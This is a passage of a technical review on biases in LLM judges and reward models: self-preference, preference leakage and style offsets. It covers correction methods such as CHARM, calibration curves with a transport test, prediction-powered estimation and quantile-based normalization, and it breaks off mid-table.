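A judge can also favor another model's text because that model's training made it write like the judge. Developers often train a new "student" model on responses generated by a stronger one, then use the stronger model, or a relative, to evaluate the student. Li and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They studied three relationships between the model that generates the training data and the judge: they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family. In each case, they found that judges favored the related student models.

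Excluding a judge from evaluating its own responses, or those of its own company's models, doesn't remove this bias if a competitor trained its model on the judge's output. The same bias may also contribute to the high scores that Zhu and colleagues found for policies trained on preference labels from language models. The scorers there were reward models, though, so the link would depend on where their training data came from.

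### Recognition, familiarity or better answers

A judge may prefer its own or related text because it recognizes the text as its own, because it favors wording it can easily predict, or because the text is better.

Awuni and colleagues' judges disagreed about the same response, which better answers can't explain. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked it, and differences in position or in how generous judges were overall didn't account for this.

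The evidence that judges prefer their own output because they recognize it is mainly a correlation. Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference where judges were better at identifying their own output. But *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models tend to claim authorship of text they consider good, which partly explains why stronger models seem better at recognizing their own. When a judge prefers a response and also claims to have written it, both may only reflect that it considers the response good.

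If judges prefer their own answers because they recognize them, naming the author should strengthen that preference. In the medical study, naming the models instead reduced self-preference by about 8%. Hiding names is therefore a weak safeguard, because most of the preference doesn't depend on them. In a different setting, however, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge whether a choice was its own or another model's biased its evaluations.

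That study also ran a test without labels, in which judges evaluated selections made by different models instead of their writing. This removed each model's writing style but kept its characteristic pattern of choices. Self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judge. The study treats this as evidence against familiarity as the cause, since a judge's own choices should still be the most familiar to it. But the result also fits a preference for familiar wording, because the test removed that wording.

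Familiar wording probably explains part of the effect. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the family preference shrank by more than half after an adjustment for how probable each text was under the judge model. The experiments here don't settle how much of the remaining preference comes from recognition, because none of them varies a judge's ability to recognize a text while keeping the text equally predictable.

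### What happens inside a judge

Changing a judge's input can show that a cue affects the score, but not how it does so. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also intervened in the judge's internal computation. They first attached cues to answers and had seven judges rate them from 1 to 10. Several of the cues left the answer's wording unchanged. A note that 87% of reviewers found the response unhelpful lowered one judge's ratings, those of Llama-3.1-8B, by 1.56 points on average. Putting "GPT-2:" in front of an answer lowered its ratings by 0.38, while "GPT-4:" made almost no difference. Even a note that 92% of reviewers had found the response helpful lowered its ratings by 0.46. All seven judges penalized unfavorable cues more than they rewarded favorable ones.

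A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Xu and colleagues compared Llama's activations for answers with and without a cue, and estimated the direction in which each cue shifted them. They then gave Llama answers without the cue and added the shift to its activations at a single layer. They measured the effect as the average number of points scores would have to move to turn the original distribution into the new one.

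| Change to one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Movement in scores, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Direction estimated for the cue | 0.85 to 3.43 points |
| Direction estimated for a different cue | 0.51 to 1.38 points |
| Random direction of the same size | 0.14 to 0.31 points |

The direction for unfavorable reviews moved scores the most, by 3.43 points. For the three cues tested this way, subtracting a cue's direction from answers that contained the cue removed 52 to 62% of the cue's effect. The judge's response to a cue is therefore at least partly separable from the rest of its computation. The direction for one cue also works to some extent for others, so it may partly encode a general signal for a low score.

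The size of these score changes is a poor measure of how strong the bias is in normal use. Xu and colleagues estimated the directions from cases where the score had changed by at least two points, then searched for the intervention strength that changed scores the most within set limits. Using the direction for unfavorable reviews produced scores with a rank correlation of only 0.58 with the old ones, so the intervention reordered the answers as well as lowering their scores. They conclude that these directions are sufficient to change scores, not that the judge ordinarily relies on them.

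The activations also helped to predict errors. Xu and colleagues tested a simple predictor based on them on three sets of questions that they had not used to estimate the directions. Given one case where the judge would mark an answer down and one where it wouldn't, the predictor ranked the first higher 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text did so about 63% of the time. However, both methods require a specific cue, and a policy's responses on a leaderboard don't come with a note about reviewers. These results don't show whether ordinary differences in style leave equally clear traces.

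### From a preference for a feature to a policy offset

Like the preference for length in the earlier example, a judge's preference for Markdown becomes a policy offset when one policy uses more of it than another. The style scores give an idea of the size. Suppose policies A and B write equally good responses. A uses Markdown in 90% of its responses and B in 30%, independently of each other. If the judge has a style score of b and no preference between responses in the same format, then

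A's margin = b × (0.9 − 0.3),

where the margin is A's share of wins minus its share of losses. With Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.68, the margin is 0.41, which corresponds to a win rate of about 70% for two policies of equal quality. With GPT-4o's score of 0.10 the win rate is 53%. If both policies used Markdown equally often, it would be 50% under either judge.

If quality means human preference, only part of that 70% is bias. Annotators who choose Markdown 57% of the time have a style score of 0.14, assuming no ties, and would give A a win rate of about 54%. The judge overrates A by the remaining 16 points. The effect would be smaller between policies of very different quality, because form would decide fewer of the comparisons.

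Length affects scores in the same way, but whether it raises or lowers them depends on the judge. If A also pads its responses, Llama 3.3 70B will raise A's score further, while Claude Sonnet 4 may lower it slightly. This could help explain why judges in real battles favor different providers, and why a judge's own provider is such a poor predictor of which ones it favors. A judge can favor a company's policies just by preferring features that are common in their writing, regardless of which company made the judge.

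Zhu and colleagues counted emoji and bold text in responses because the offset also depends on the policies' habits. If A's developer tells it to use Markdown in only 30% of its responses, the offset in the example disappears, even though the judge and the quality of A's answers stay the same.

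## Correcting scores with human labels

An evaluator who knows that a judge favors Markdown might try to estimate the strength of that preference from the judge's own verdicts and then subtract it. The verdicts don't contain enough information for this. Suppose the chance that a judge picks response a over response b depends on

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b),

where θ is quality, x is 1 for a response with Markdown and 0 for one without, and c is the strength of the bias. Adding 1 to the quality of every Markdown response and subtracting 1 from c leaves every prediction unchanged. The same verdicts therefore fit both a biased judge and an unbiased judge that saw better Markdown responses. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, confirmed this on 48 sets of real comparisons. Every value of c fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no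 difference.

A correction for length or format based only on verdicts must assume that the feature is unrelated to quality. In tests by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, such a correction helped when the feature and quality were nearly uncorrelated, but did harm when their correlation exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. Trusted labels can be used to check which case applies. With at least ten labeled responses, their check never enabled a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, although their sample can only rule out an error rate above 6%.

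Methods that use human labels can estimate one offset for a policy, a curve that all policies share, or a separate error for every policy. A method needs more labels if it lets more of the correction differ between policies.

### One offset per policy

Zhu and colleagues avoid collecting new labels by using votes that Chatbot Arena already has. Their method, CHARM, starts from the Elo ratings of Gemma-SimPO and GPT-4o mini, which predict that Gemma-SimPO should win 42% of comparisons. They then find the constant Δ that makes the reward model agree when they add it to all of Gemma-SimPO's scores:

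average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) = 0.42.

Suppose the reward model scores Gemma-SimPO higher on three of four prompts. An offset of about −1.8 lowers the average win probability from 0.71 to 0.42.

| Prompt | Gemma-SimPO's lead | Win probability | Lead with Δ = −1.8 | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.27 | −2.8 | 0.06 |
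| Average | | 0.71 | | 0.42 |

The response with the higher adjusted score becomes the preferred response in a new set of training pairs. In the example, the label on prompt 3 flips, so Gemma-SimPO now wins two of the four pairs, or 50%. This differs from 42% because the labels record only the winner, not the probability.

Zhu and colleagues relabeled pairs for 20,000 prompts in this way and trained each reward model on them for one pass. Subtracting 1.8 from Gemma-SimPO's scores would have been simpler, but it would have corrected only that policy's scores, and only when the evaluator knew which policy wrote a response. Retraining pushes the reward model to score the text itself differently, which might also help with other policies.

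The table shows accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench and the gap between easy and hard accuracy on the whole benchmark. The gap is larger for reward models that rely more on style.

| Reward model | Chat accuracy before | Chat accuracy after | Easy minus hard before | Easy minus hard after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 68.7% | 73.9% | 40.9 | 40.1 |
| FsfairX | 62.5% | 64.5% | 41.6 | 42.1 |
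| Mistral | 60.8% | 63.2% | 50.8 | 53.2 |
| GRM | 63.6% | 66.2% | 32.6 | 36.6 |
| BTRM | 60.0% | 60.2% | 53.6 | 57.3 |

Skywork gained the most, 5.2 points. The gain came from the new labels, not just extra training, since training Skywork on the same pairs with their original labels raised its chat accuracy by only 0.2 points. Across all of RM-Bench, the five reward models gained an average of 0.74 points.

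Zhu and colleagues conclude that CHARM makes reward models less sensitive to style, because the average scores for RM-Bench's three styles moved closer together. But the gap between easy and hard accuracy widened for four of the five reward models. The models seem to have become better at judging chat responses without relying less on length and Markdown, so the correction probably removed something more specific to Gemma-SimPO's writing.

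The correction carried over to some other policies. Skywork's win rates for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large moved closer to the Elo predictions, even though neither policy contributed to the relabeled pairs. Corrections based on other pairs of policies usually helped more when the original mismatch was larger, and did almost nothing when it was close to zero.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a corrected reward model trains better policies. They used the original and corrected versions of Skywork to choose between responses by Gemma-SimPO and GPT-4o mini, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set of choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy directly to preference pairs. They evaluated Qwen on IFEval, a set of 834 instructions that a program can check. On the loose measure, which allows extras such as an introductory line, Qwen scored 72.06 before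 training, 72.30 after training with the original Skywork and 74.46 after training with the corrected one. The corrected version's gain over the starting model amounts to 20 more instructions followed. On the strict measure, the gain was 0.96 points, or eight instructions. These results are encouraging, but the improvement is small and comes from a single training run, so it could partly be chance.

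The relabeling may have overcorrected for emoji and bold text. Emoji had appeared 2.38 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones, and relabeling reduced that ratio to 0.61. For bold text, the ratio fell from about 1.25 to 0.87. A ratio below 1 doesn't prove overcorrection. If Gemma-SimPO wrote all the emoji and won 42% of its comparisons, the ratio would be 0.42 / 0.58 = 0.72 even if emoji had no effect on the labels. But a reward model trained on these pairs may learn to treat emoji as a sign of a bad response, and then give lower scores to other policies' good responses when they contain emoji.

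A single offset is also accurate only if the reward model overrates a policy by the same amount on all prompts. Zhu and colleagues found that Skywork's Mismatch Degree for Gemma-SimPO ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions. Fitting a separate offset for each of six categories raised Skywork's average on RM-Bench by another 0.9 points. However, separate offsets require more care in choosing the target win rates. If Gemma-SimPO really is better at factual questions than its overall Elo rating implies, lowering its win rate on them to 42% would underrate it.

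### A curve from scores to labels

An offset shifts all of a policy's scores by the same amount, which doesn't help if the scores have no meaningful unit or if a point means more at one end of the scale than at the other. Causal Judge Evaluation, Landesberg and Narayan's method, instead fits a curve that converts scores into expected labels. A cheap judge scores every response, and a more expensive source, which they call the *oracle*, labels a random sample of one base policy's responses.

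Isotonic regression then fits those labels with a curve that never falls as the score increases. Suppose responses with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have labels of 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. The labels at 4 and 6 are in the wrong order, so the regression replaces both with their average, and the curve becomes 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is still 0.55, so the curve neither overstates nor understates the base policy's average quality.

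This curve gives a short and a long response the same estimate if they have the same score, even if the judge favors length. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend a version with two stages. A flexible regression first predicts the label from the score and the length. The isotonic curve then converts each response's rank on that prediction into an estimate. If long responses with a score of 6 tend to have lower labels than short ones, they now get lower estimates. The evaluator learns from the labels how length relates to quality and doesn't have to assume that the two are unrelated.

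To evaluate another policy, the evaluator scores its responses, converts the scores with the curve and takes the average. Where labels are available, a second term corrects that average:

estimate = average of f(S) over all responses + average of (Y − f(S)) over the labeled ones,

where S is the score and length, f is the fitted curve and Y is the label. If the converted scores average 0.70 and the labels are on average 0.04 below the curve, the estimate is 0.66. For each labeled response, Landesberg and Narayan use a curve fitted without it, because a curve fits its own training data too closely. The second term removes a policy's own error only if some of the labels are for that policy's responses. Labels from the base policy can correct a badly fitted curve but can't show that another policy needs a different one.

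The *transport test* checks whether the curve f gives the right average quality for a new policy. The evaluator labels a sample of the policy's responses (Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200) and computes the average of Y − f(S), where Y is a response's label and S is its score. This mean residual estimates the gap between the policy's true average quality and the curve's prediction. If it differs significantly from zero, Landesberg and Narayan advise fitting a new curve for that policy or refusing to report its absolute quality.

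### The test on five policies

Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 Arena prompts. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that deliberately gave confusing, unhelpful responses. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5 was the oracle. The table shows averages over experiments with different numbers of prompts and labels, and its last column leaves out the unhelpful policy.

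| Estimate | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error in a policy's average (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Isotonic curve | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Curve with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

Calibration reduced the error in absolute quality by about 70%, but it changed the ranking much less. This is expected, because a single rising curve converts every policy's scores, and such a curve rarely changes the order of two averages. Adding response length helped the ranking more, because it can separate policies whose responses differ in length. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful policy and are presumably easy to rank. If all the errors were in the other six, accuracy on those six rose from about 85% to 91%.

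The confidence intervals improved the most. The 95% intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value because they ignored the judge's bias. Intervals around the calibrated estimates were still too narrow when the calculation treated the curve as exact, and contained the true value only 15 to 52% of the time. Resampling the prompts, refitting the curve each time, and including the correction term raised this to about 95%.

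The three ordinary policies passed the transport test. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the curve's scores for it were too high by almost a third of the scale on average. The policy still ranked last, and Landesberg and Narayan withheld only its absolute score. In a separate experiment on programming problems, GPT-4o mini judged its own solutions and the residual was −0.065, which is consistent with self-preference.

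The three passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three policies are Llama models and probably write much like the base policy. The experiment shows that a cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, can learn to predict an expensive one from the same company. But the oracle, GPT-5, is also a language model, so any bias the two share counts as quality. With human labels, the same procedure would measure agreement with people, though each label would cost much more.

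### What the transport test can miss or misattribute

A policy can pass the test even when the curve misjudges many of its responses. If the curve overrates a policy's long responses by 0.1 and underrates an equal number of short ones by 0.1, the mean residual is zero and the policy's estimated average is correct. But anyone who uses the curve to filter the responses will keep too many long ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the residuals within each tenth of the score range.

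A test on a small sample can also miss an error. In the paper's test, with four policies to check, a policy's mean residual is significant only if it is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean must be at least 0.07 from zero with 50 labels per policy, or 0.035 with 200. Policies near the top of a leaderboard may differ by less than that.

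A failed test shows that the curve doesn't fit the policy, but not that the judge is biased. In the two-cause model, if quality makes up half the variance in each policy's scores, an evaluator who fits a curve to policy A, which has a mean quality of 5 and no offset, gets f(s) = 5 + 0.5(s − 5).

| New policy | Mean quality | Offset | Mean score | Estimate from A's curve | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
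| Worse, scored fairly | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Equally good, overrated | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Worse, underrated | 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The worse policy fails even though the judge scores it without bias, and it passes if the judge subtracts two points from the score of each of its responses. The unhelpful policy was designed to be much worse than the base policy, so some of its −0.31 probably comes from random error in the judge's scores. Conversely, the estimate for a new policy that is better than the base policy could be too low, especially if its scores are above the range of the labeled ones, where an isotonic curve is flat.

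When policies differ in quality but not in offset, another correction works better. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares methods that measure the judge's average error directly with methods that model its error rates. The usual error-rate method, Rogan-Gladen, comes from medical screening and applies to verdicts of pass or fail. It estimates the share of good responses as

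(share passed − pass rate of bad responses) / (pass rate of good responses − pass rate of bad responses).

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones. If 20% of a policy's responses are good, the judge passes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of them, and the formula correctly gives (0.42 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.2. Suppose an evaluator instead fits a curve to a policy with 50% good responses. On that policy, 75% of passed responses and 12.5% of failed ones are good. Applying these rates to the weaker policy gives 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.125 ≈ 0.39, almost twice the true share.

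Landesberg and Narayan saw the same effect when they changed the share of wins in the data used to fit the correction. With 30% or 70% wins instead of the true 51%, the estimate from their curve was off by 0.14, while the average bias of Rogan-Gladen stayed below 0.007. When the shares matched, their curve was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen. Rogan-Gladen loses precision because it reduces each score to pass or fail, and because it divides by the difference between the two pass rates, which can be small. It also assumes that those rates are the same for every policy. A policy that presents its wrong answers unusually well breaks both this assumption and the assumption of a shared curve.

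### Labels for every policy

The transport test makes a shared curve more expensive to use. Landesberg and Narayan report that with labels for 5% of the base policy's responses, or about 250 labels, they ranked the policies with 99% accuracy at one-fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. That comparison leaves out the transport test, which would take 800 more labels at 200 for each of the other four policies. An evaluator who collects those labels can also use them to correct each policy's scores separately.

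*Prediction-powered estimation* does this without assuming that policies have anything in common. It takes the judge's average over many of a policy's responses and adds the average of human label minus judge verdict on a small labeled sample from the same policy. If a judge passes 80% of 10,000 responses, and its pass rate on 200 labeled ones is 12 points higher than the human labelers', the estimate is 68%. If the labeled responses are a random sample, the estimate is right on average no matter how biased the judge is. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise, and evaluators can prevent that by giving the judge's verdicts less weight.

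Human labels matter most for new policies that are better than the judge. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that such a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and its answers are used as the answer key. Policy A gets the same 80 right and five more, and policy B gets those 80 and ten more. Each question that a policy gets right and the judge gets wrong is marked as an error, so A scores 95 and B scores only 90, although B is better.

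A judge that usually agrees with humans can still rank two policies in the wrong order. If it agrees with them on 90% of a policy's responses, its average for that policy can be up to 10 points too high or too low, with the largest error occurring when all the disagreements go in the same direction. At that agreement rate, two policies' averages would have to differ by more than 20 points for the rate alone to guarantee their order.

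### How many labels a judge can save

The value of a judge in prediction-powered estimation depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels across one policy's responses. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can stretch a set of labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²),

however many verdicts the judge gives. Their proof covers pass-or-fail labels and verdicts on randomly sampled responses. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 labels are worth at most 267. With 0.7 they are worth 392, and with 0.9 about 1,050.

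The correlation is low when the policy is as accurate as the judge. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the policy answers correctly, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time, and the judge's verdicts on it are also right 90% of the time. Even if the judge catches every error the policy makes, it also wrongly rejects another 10% of the responses, so half of the responses it rejects are right. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and 200 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 360 labels alone. If all the judge's errors were instead accepting wrong responses, it would accept every response, and its verdicts would add no information.

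On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the factor was usually below 2, and often well below. It exceeded 2 when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a probability from the judge instead of a verdict raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below 2 for policies about as good as the judge.

The bound is looser when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many errors as the policy can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of 4. This could happen on tasks where checking an answer takes less skill than finding it, or where there is enough data to train a specialized evaluator.

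The 14-fold saving that Landesberg and Narayan report is consistent with the bound. They used the base policy's labels for all five policies, which is valid only if the same curve holds for all five, whereas Dorner and colleagues assume that nothing learned about one policy applies to another. Savings much larger than a factor of 2 on a new, strong policy therefore require either an assumption about what it shares with older policies or a judge that is better at judging than the policy is at the task.

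Comparing policies is more complicated because sites like Arena choose which policies to compare partly based on earlier votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, adapt the method to this setting. They give more weight to votes on pairs that the site rarely shows, and use the votes to learn how much to rely on the judge for each pair. In simulations, this cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53%. They also prove that, unless the judge is perfect, a site must keep showing every pair some of the time for the ranking to stay reliable. Such savings matter because human votes are scarce. In October 2026, the votes on Arena's mathematics leaderboard were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top policy.

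### Arena's AutoEval

A newly released policy has no votes. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which it describes as providing "immediate, calibrated model ratings" until votes arrive. Arena first trains a reward model on millions of human votes from its site. To rate a new policy, it takes prompts and responses from the site and has the new policy answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both responses, and Arena converts the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new policy's response. Arena then combines these artificial votes with the human votes on other policies and calculates a rating in the usual way. It labels the result as an AutoEval score on the leaderboard and updates it once enough people have voted.

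Arena tested this with a reward model trained on data up to the end of April 2026 and more than 40 policies released later. The rank correlation with ratings from human votes was above 0.98. When two policies were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval ordered them correctly over 90% of the time, and when they were more than 15 points apart, it always did. A 10-point Elo lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%. Skywork's scores for Gemma-SimPO implied a rating about 290 points higher than the human one. A reward model trained on recent votes about many policies can evidently avoid offsets that large for most new policies, at least when Arena's voters define quality.

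However, AutoEval doesn't correct an individual policy's score with human labels for that policy. The human votes it uses only fix the positions of the other policies. If the reward model overrates the new policy, every artificial vote is too favorable, and votes about other policies can't reveal the error. Most, but not all, of the AutoEval scores in the test were well within the confidence intervals of the human ratings. The rank correlation can also be high despite a large error for a single policy, as happened with Gemma-SimPO on AlpacaEval. Such an error is most likely for a policy whose writing differs from that of earlier policies. Once people vote on the new policy, their votes serve as its transport test, since the gap between the two ratings shows the size of the reward model's error.

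## Quantile normalization and other corrections without labels

Arena's AutoEval relies on millions of human votes. An evaluator with no votes or labels has only the scores, and often rescales them until the policies look comparable. Quantile normalization is an especially strong form of rescaling because it matches whole distributions, not just their averages. It can remove a policy offset, but it removes a real difference in quality just as thoroughly, and the evaluator can't tell from the scores which one was removed.

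### How quantile normalization works

Biologists developed the method for microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Two samples can give different readings only because a laboratory processed them differently. Hicks and Irizarry (2015), in *quantro*, describe an algorithm that removes such differences. With policies in place of samples and prompts in place of genes, it has four steps:

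1. Sort each policy's scores from lowest to highest.
2. Average the policies' lowest scores, then their second-lowest scores, and so on.
3. Replace each score with the average for its rank.
4. Put the new scores back in the original order of the prompts.

Suppose policy B scores 4 points higher than policy A on three prompts and the same on a fourth. A's sorted scores are 5, 6, 7 and 8, and B's are 8, 9, 10 and 11. The averages at each rank are 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5.

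| Prompt | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 9.5 | 8 | 8 |

B's average lead of 3 points disappears. Its lead on the first three prompts shrinks from 4 points to 1, and A gains a 3-point lead on the fourth prompt, where the two had tied. Hicks and Irizarry warn of both effects in gene data, where the method removes global differences and can create differences in genes that had none.

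Quantile normalization assumes that every sample has the same distribution. As *Data-driven normalization strategies for high-throughput quantitative RT-PCR* explains, this means that if the activity of one gene rises, that of another falls. Applied to policies, it means that no policy is better overall, so one that is better on some prompts must be worse on others.

Methods for reward models often use only the ranking step of quantile normalization, replacing each score with the fraction of scores in some set that it exceeds. The result depends on whether that set contains the policy's own scores, the pooled scores of all policies, or the scores of a reference policy.

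### Ranking within each policy

Ranking each policy's responses only against one another gives every policy the same distribution of positions. Suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly and gives policy A's five responses 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and policy B's 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If each response's position is the midpoint of its fifth of the ranking, both policies get positions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Both average 0.5, although A's worst response is better than B's best.

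A developer who then keeps the top 40% of the ten responses gets the top two from each policy, which keeps B's 4 and 5 and drops A's 6, 7 and 8. The selected responses have an average quality of 7, compared with 8.5 for the top four by raw score. The scorer made no errors in this example, so normalization caused the whole loss.

Subtracting each policy's average score, with or without then dividing by its standard deviation, gives every policy an average of zero, so they all tie on a leaderboard of average scores. Quantile normalization also removes differences in the spread and shape of the scores, such as those that arise when one policy occasionally fails badly.

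### Ranking over the pool

Ranking all the policies' responses together preserves the order of their scores, so a threshold that keeps the top 40% selects the same responses as it would with the raw scores. For the same reason, pooled ranking can't remove a policy offset. If B's style adds 2 points to the score of every response without improving its quality, B's responses are still ranked by those inflated scores.

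Replacing pooled scores with their ranks can change the order of policy averages. Suppose policy A scores 0, 0 and 10 on three prompts, and policy B scores 1 on each. A's mean score is 3.33 and B's is 1. When the six scores are ranked together from lowest to highest, the two 0s share rank 1.5, the three 1s share rank 4, and the 10 has rank 6. A's mean rank is then (1.5 + 1.5 + 6) / 3 = 3, while B's is 4, so B now has the higher average.

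With two policies, the mean rank shows how often a randomly chosen response from one beats a randomly chosen response from the other. Here B wins six of the nine possible pairings. The mean rank is a better summary than the mean score if the 10 is exaggerated, because ranking limits the effect of a few inflated scores. But if A's third response really is ten times as valuable as B's, ranking discards most of that difference.

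The result also depends on which other policies are in the pool. Suppose two more policies join and score 5 on all three prompts. Their six responses rank between the 1s and the 10, which moves A's 10 from rank 6 to rank 12. A's mean rank rises to 5 while B's stays at 4, so A leads again, although neither policy's scores have changed.

### Ranking against a reference policy

The third version samples responses to each prompt from a reference policy and ranks every other response against them. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call the result the *calibrated reward*, although it uses no outside labels and so is a normalization in the sense used here. For a response y to prompt x, with z drawn from the reference policy, it is

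C(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½ P(r(x, y) = r(x, z)).

If a response scores higher than 70 of 100 reference responses and ties with none, C is about 0.7. Balashankar and colleagues prove several properties of C.

- It never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, though it can turn a difference into a tie.
- It stays the same if someone rescales the rewards on a prompt in any way that keeps their order. Adding a constant to all scores on the prompt therefore has no effect.
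- If no two responses have the same reward, the reference policy's own responses have positions spread evenly from 0 to 1, whatever the policy and the reward model.
- A policy's average position is its win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model.

The reference policy's positions are evenly spread by definition, because a response from that policy has a 30% chance of being in the bottom 30% of its responses, and the same holds for any other percentage. So the reference policy always averages 0.5, however good or bad it is. A response at position 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the reference policy's responses, but it may still be poor if the reference policy is weak.

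A policy much better than the reference has most of its positions close to 1. Suppose every policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the reference averages 0. A policy that averages 1 has a mean position of 0.76, which is 0.26 above the reference. Raising a policy's average from 3 to 4 increases its mean position by only 0.015, from 0.983 to 0.998. Sampling error can easily hide a gap that small. With 100 reference responses, Balashankar and colleagues' bound guarantees, with 95% probability, only that the estimated positions on a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones.

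This version doesn't remove a policy offset either. If a policy's responses are as good as the reference policy's but its style earns 2 extra points, its mean position is 0.92 when it should be 0.5. If the reference policy has the same offset, the two cancel, but a third policy of equal quality without the offset now gets 0.08. Changing the reference can also reverse a ranking. Suppose policy A always scores 5, while policy B scores 10 on 40% of prompts and 0 on the rest. A always beats a reference that always scores 4 and never beats one that always scores 7, while B beats either reference on 40% of prompts.

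### What InfAlign and QRPO use it for

Balashankar and colleagues use the ranks to train a policy to beat the model it started from, not to compare unrelated policies. Because the starting model is also the reference, maximizing the average position maximizes the win rate over that model, which is the goal. For policies that will later use best-of-N sampling, they apply a further function that gives more weight to the highest positions.

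On assistant dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, training on the plain positions gave better win rates than competing methods at the same distance from the starting model. On summaries of Reddit posts, it did about as well as those methods. Adjusting for best-of-4 sampling improved the win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries. A larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time picked the winners, so the results don't show that people would prefer the new policies by the same margins.

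Balashankar and colleagues also report that the method reduces reliance on misleading features. They added "Sure" to the start of the preferred responses in the helpfulness training data, then tested reward models on pairs where the *rejected* response began with it. The calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than the uncalibrated ones. If a reward model scores the rejected response higher, ranking both responses against the same references can at most produce a tie, so ranking alone can't explain the gain. It presumably comes from some other difference between the two kinds of model, such as how they were trained.

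Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), use the even spread to solve a mathematical problem. The best policy under the standard training objective makes each response more or less likely than the starting model does, in proportion to exp(r / β). Turning these weights into probabilities requires dividing by their average over the starting model's responses,

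Z(x) = average of exp(r(x, y) / β).

Rare responses with very high rewards dominate this average. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Methods such as DPO avoid the problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so that Z cancels. QRPO replaces the reward with its position among the starting model's responses. Because those positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average has an exact value that is the same for every prompt:

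Z = β(exp(1 / β) − 1).

Training can then use single responses and their rewards instead of pairs of responses. This helps on tasks such as programming, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. On LeetCode problems, a Llama 8B model trained with QRPO passed an average of 32.7% of tests, compared with 30.2% for DPO.

The experiments also fit the prediction that strong responses have positions close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. More references steadily improved training when the training responses came from the starting model, but made little difference when the responses came from a stronger model, because those rewards were in the sparse upper tail of the reference distribution. If a response beats nearly everything the reference policy writes, extra references mostly just place it near the top again. Knowing that a response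 is near the top is enough to train a weaker model to imitate it, but not to decide which of two strong policies is better.

Policies trained with QRPO also showed less length bias than those trained with DPO. Ranking is probably not the reason, because REBEL, which uses raw reward differences, also showed little length bias. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that QRPO and REBEL both benefited from directly using a reward model designed to counteract length bias, whereas DPO lost that information by reducing the rewards to preferences.

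### Two worlds with the same scores

No method that uses only the scores, including the three versions, can distinguish a policy offset from a difference in quality. To prove this, we only need to describe two worlds where each response's score is the same in both, but the correct ranking of the policies differs.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's mean quality | 5 | 5 |
| A's offset | 0 | 0 |
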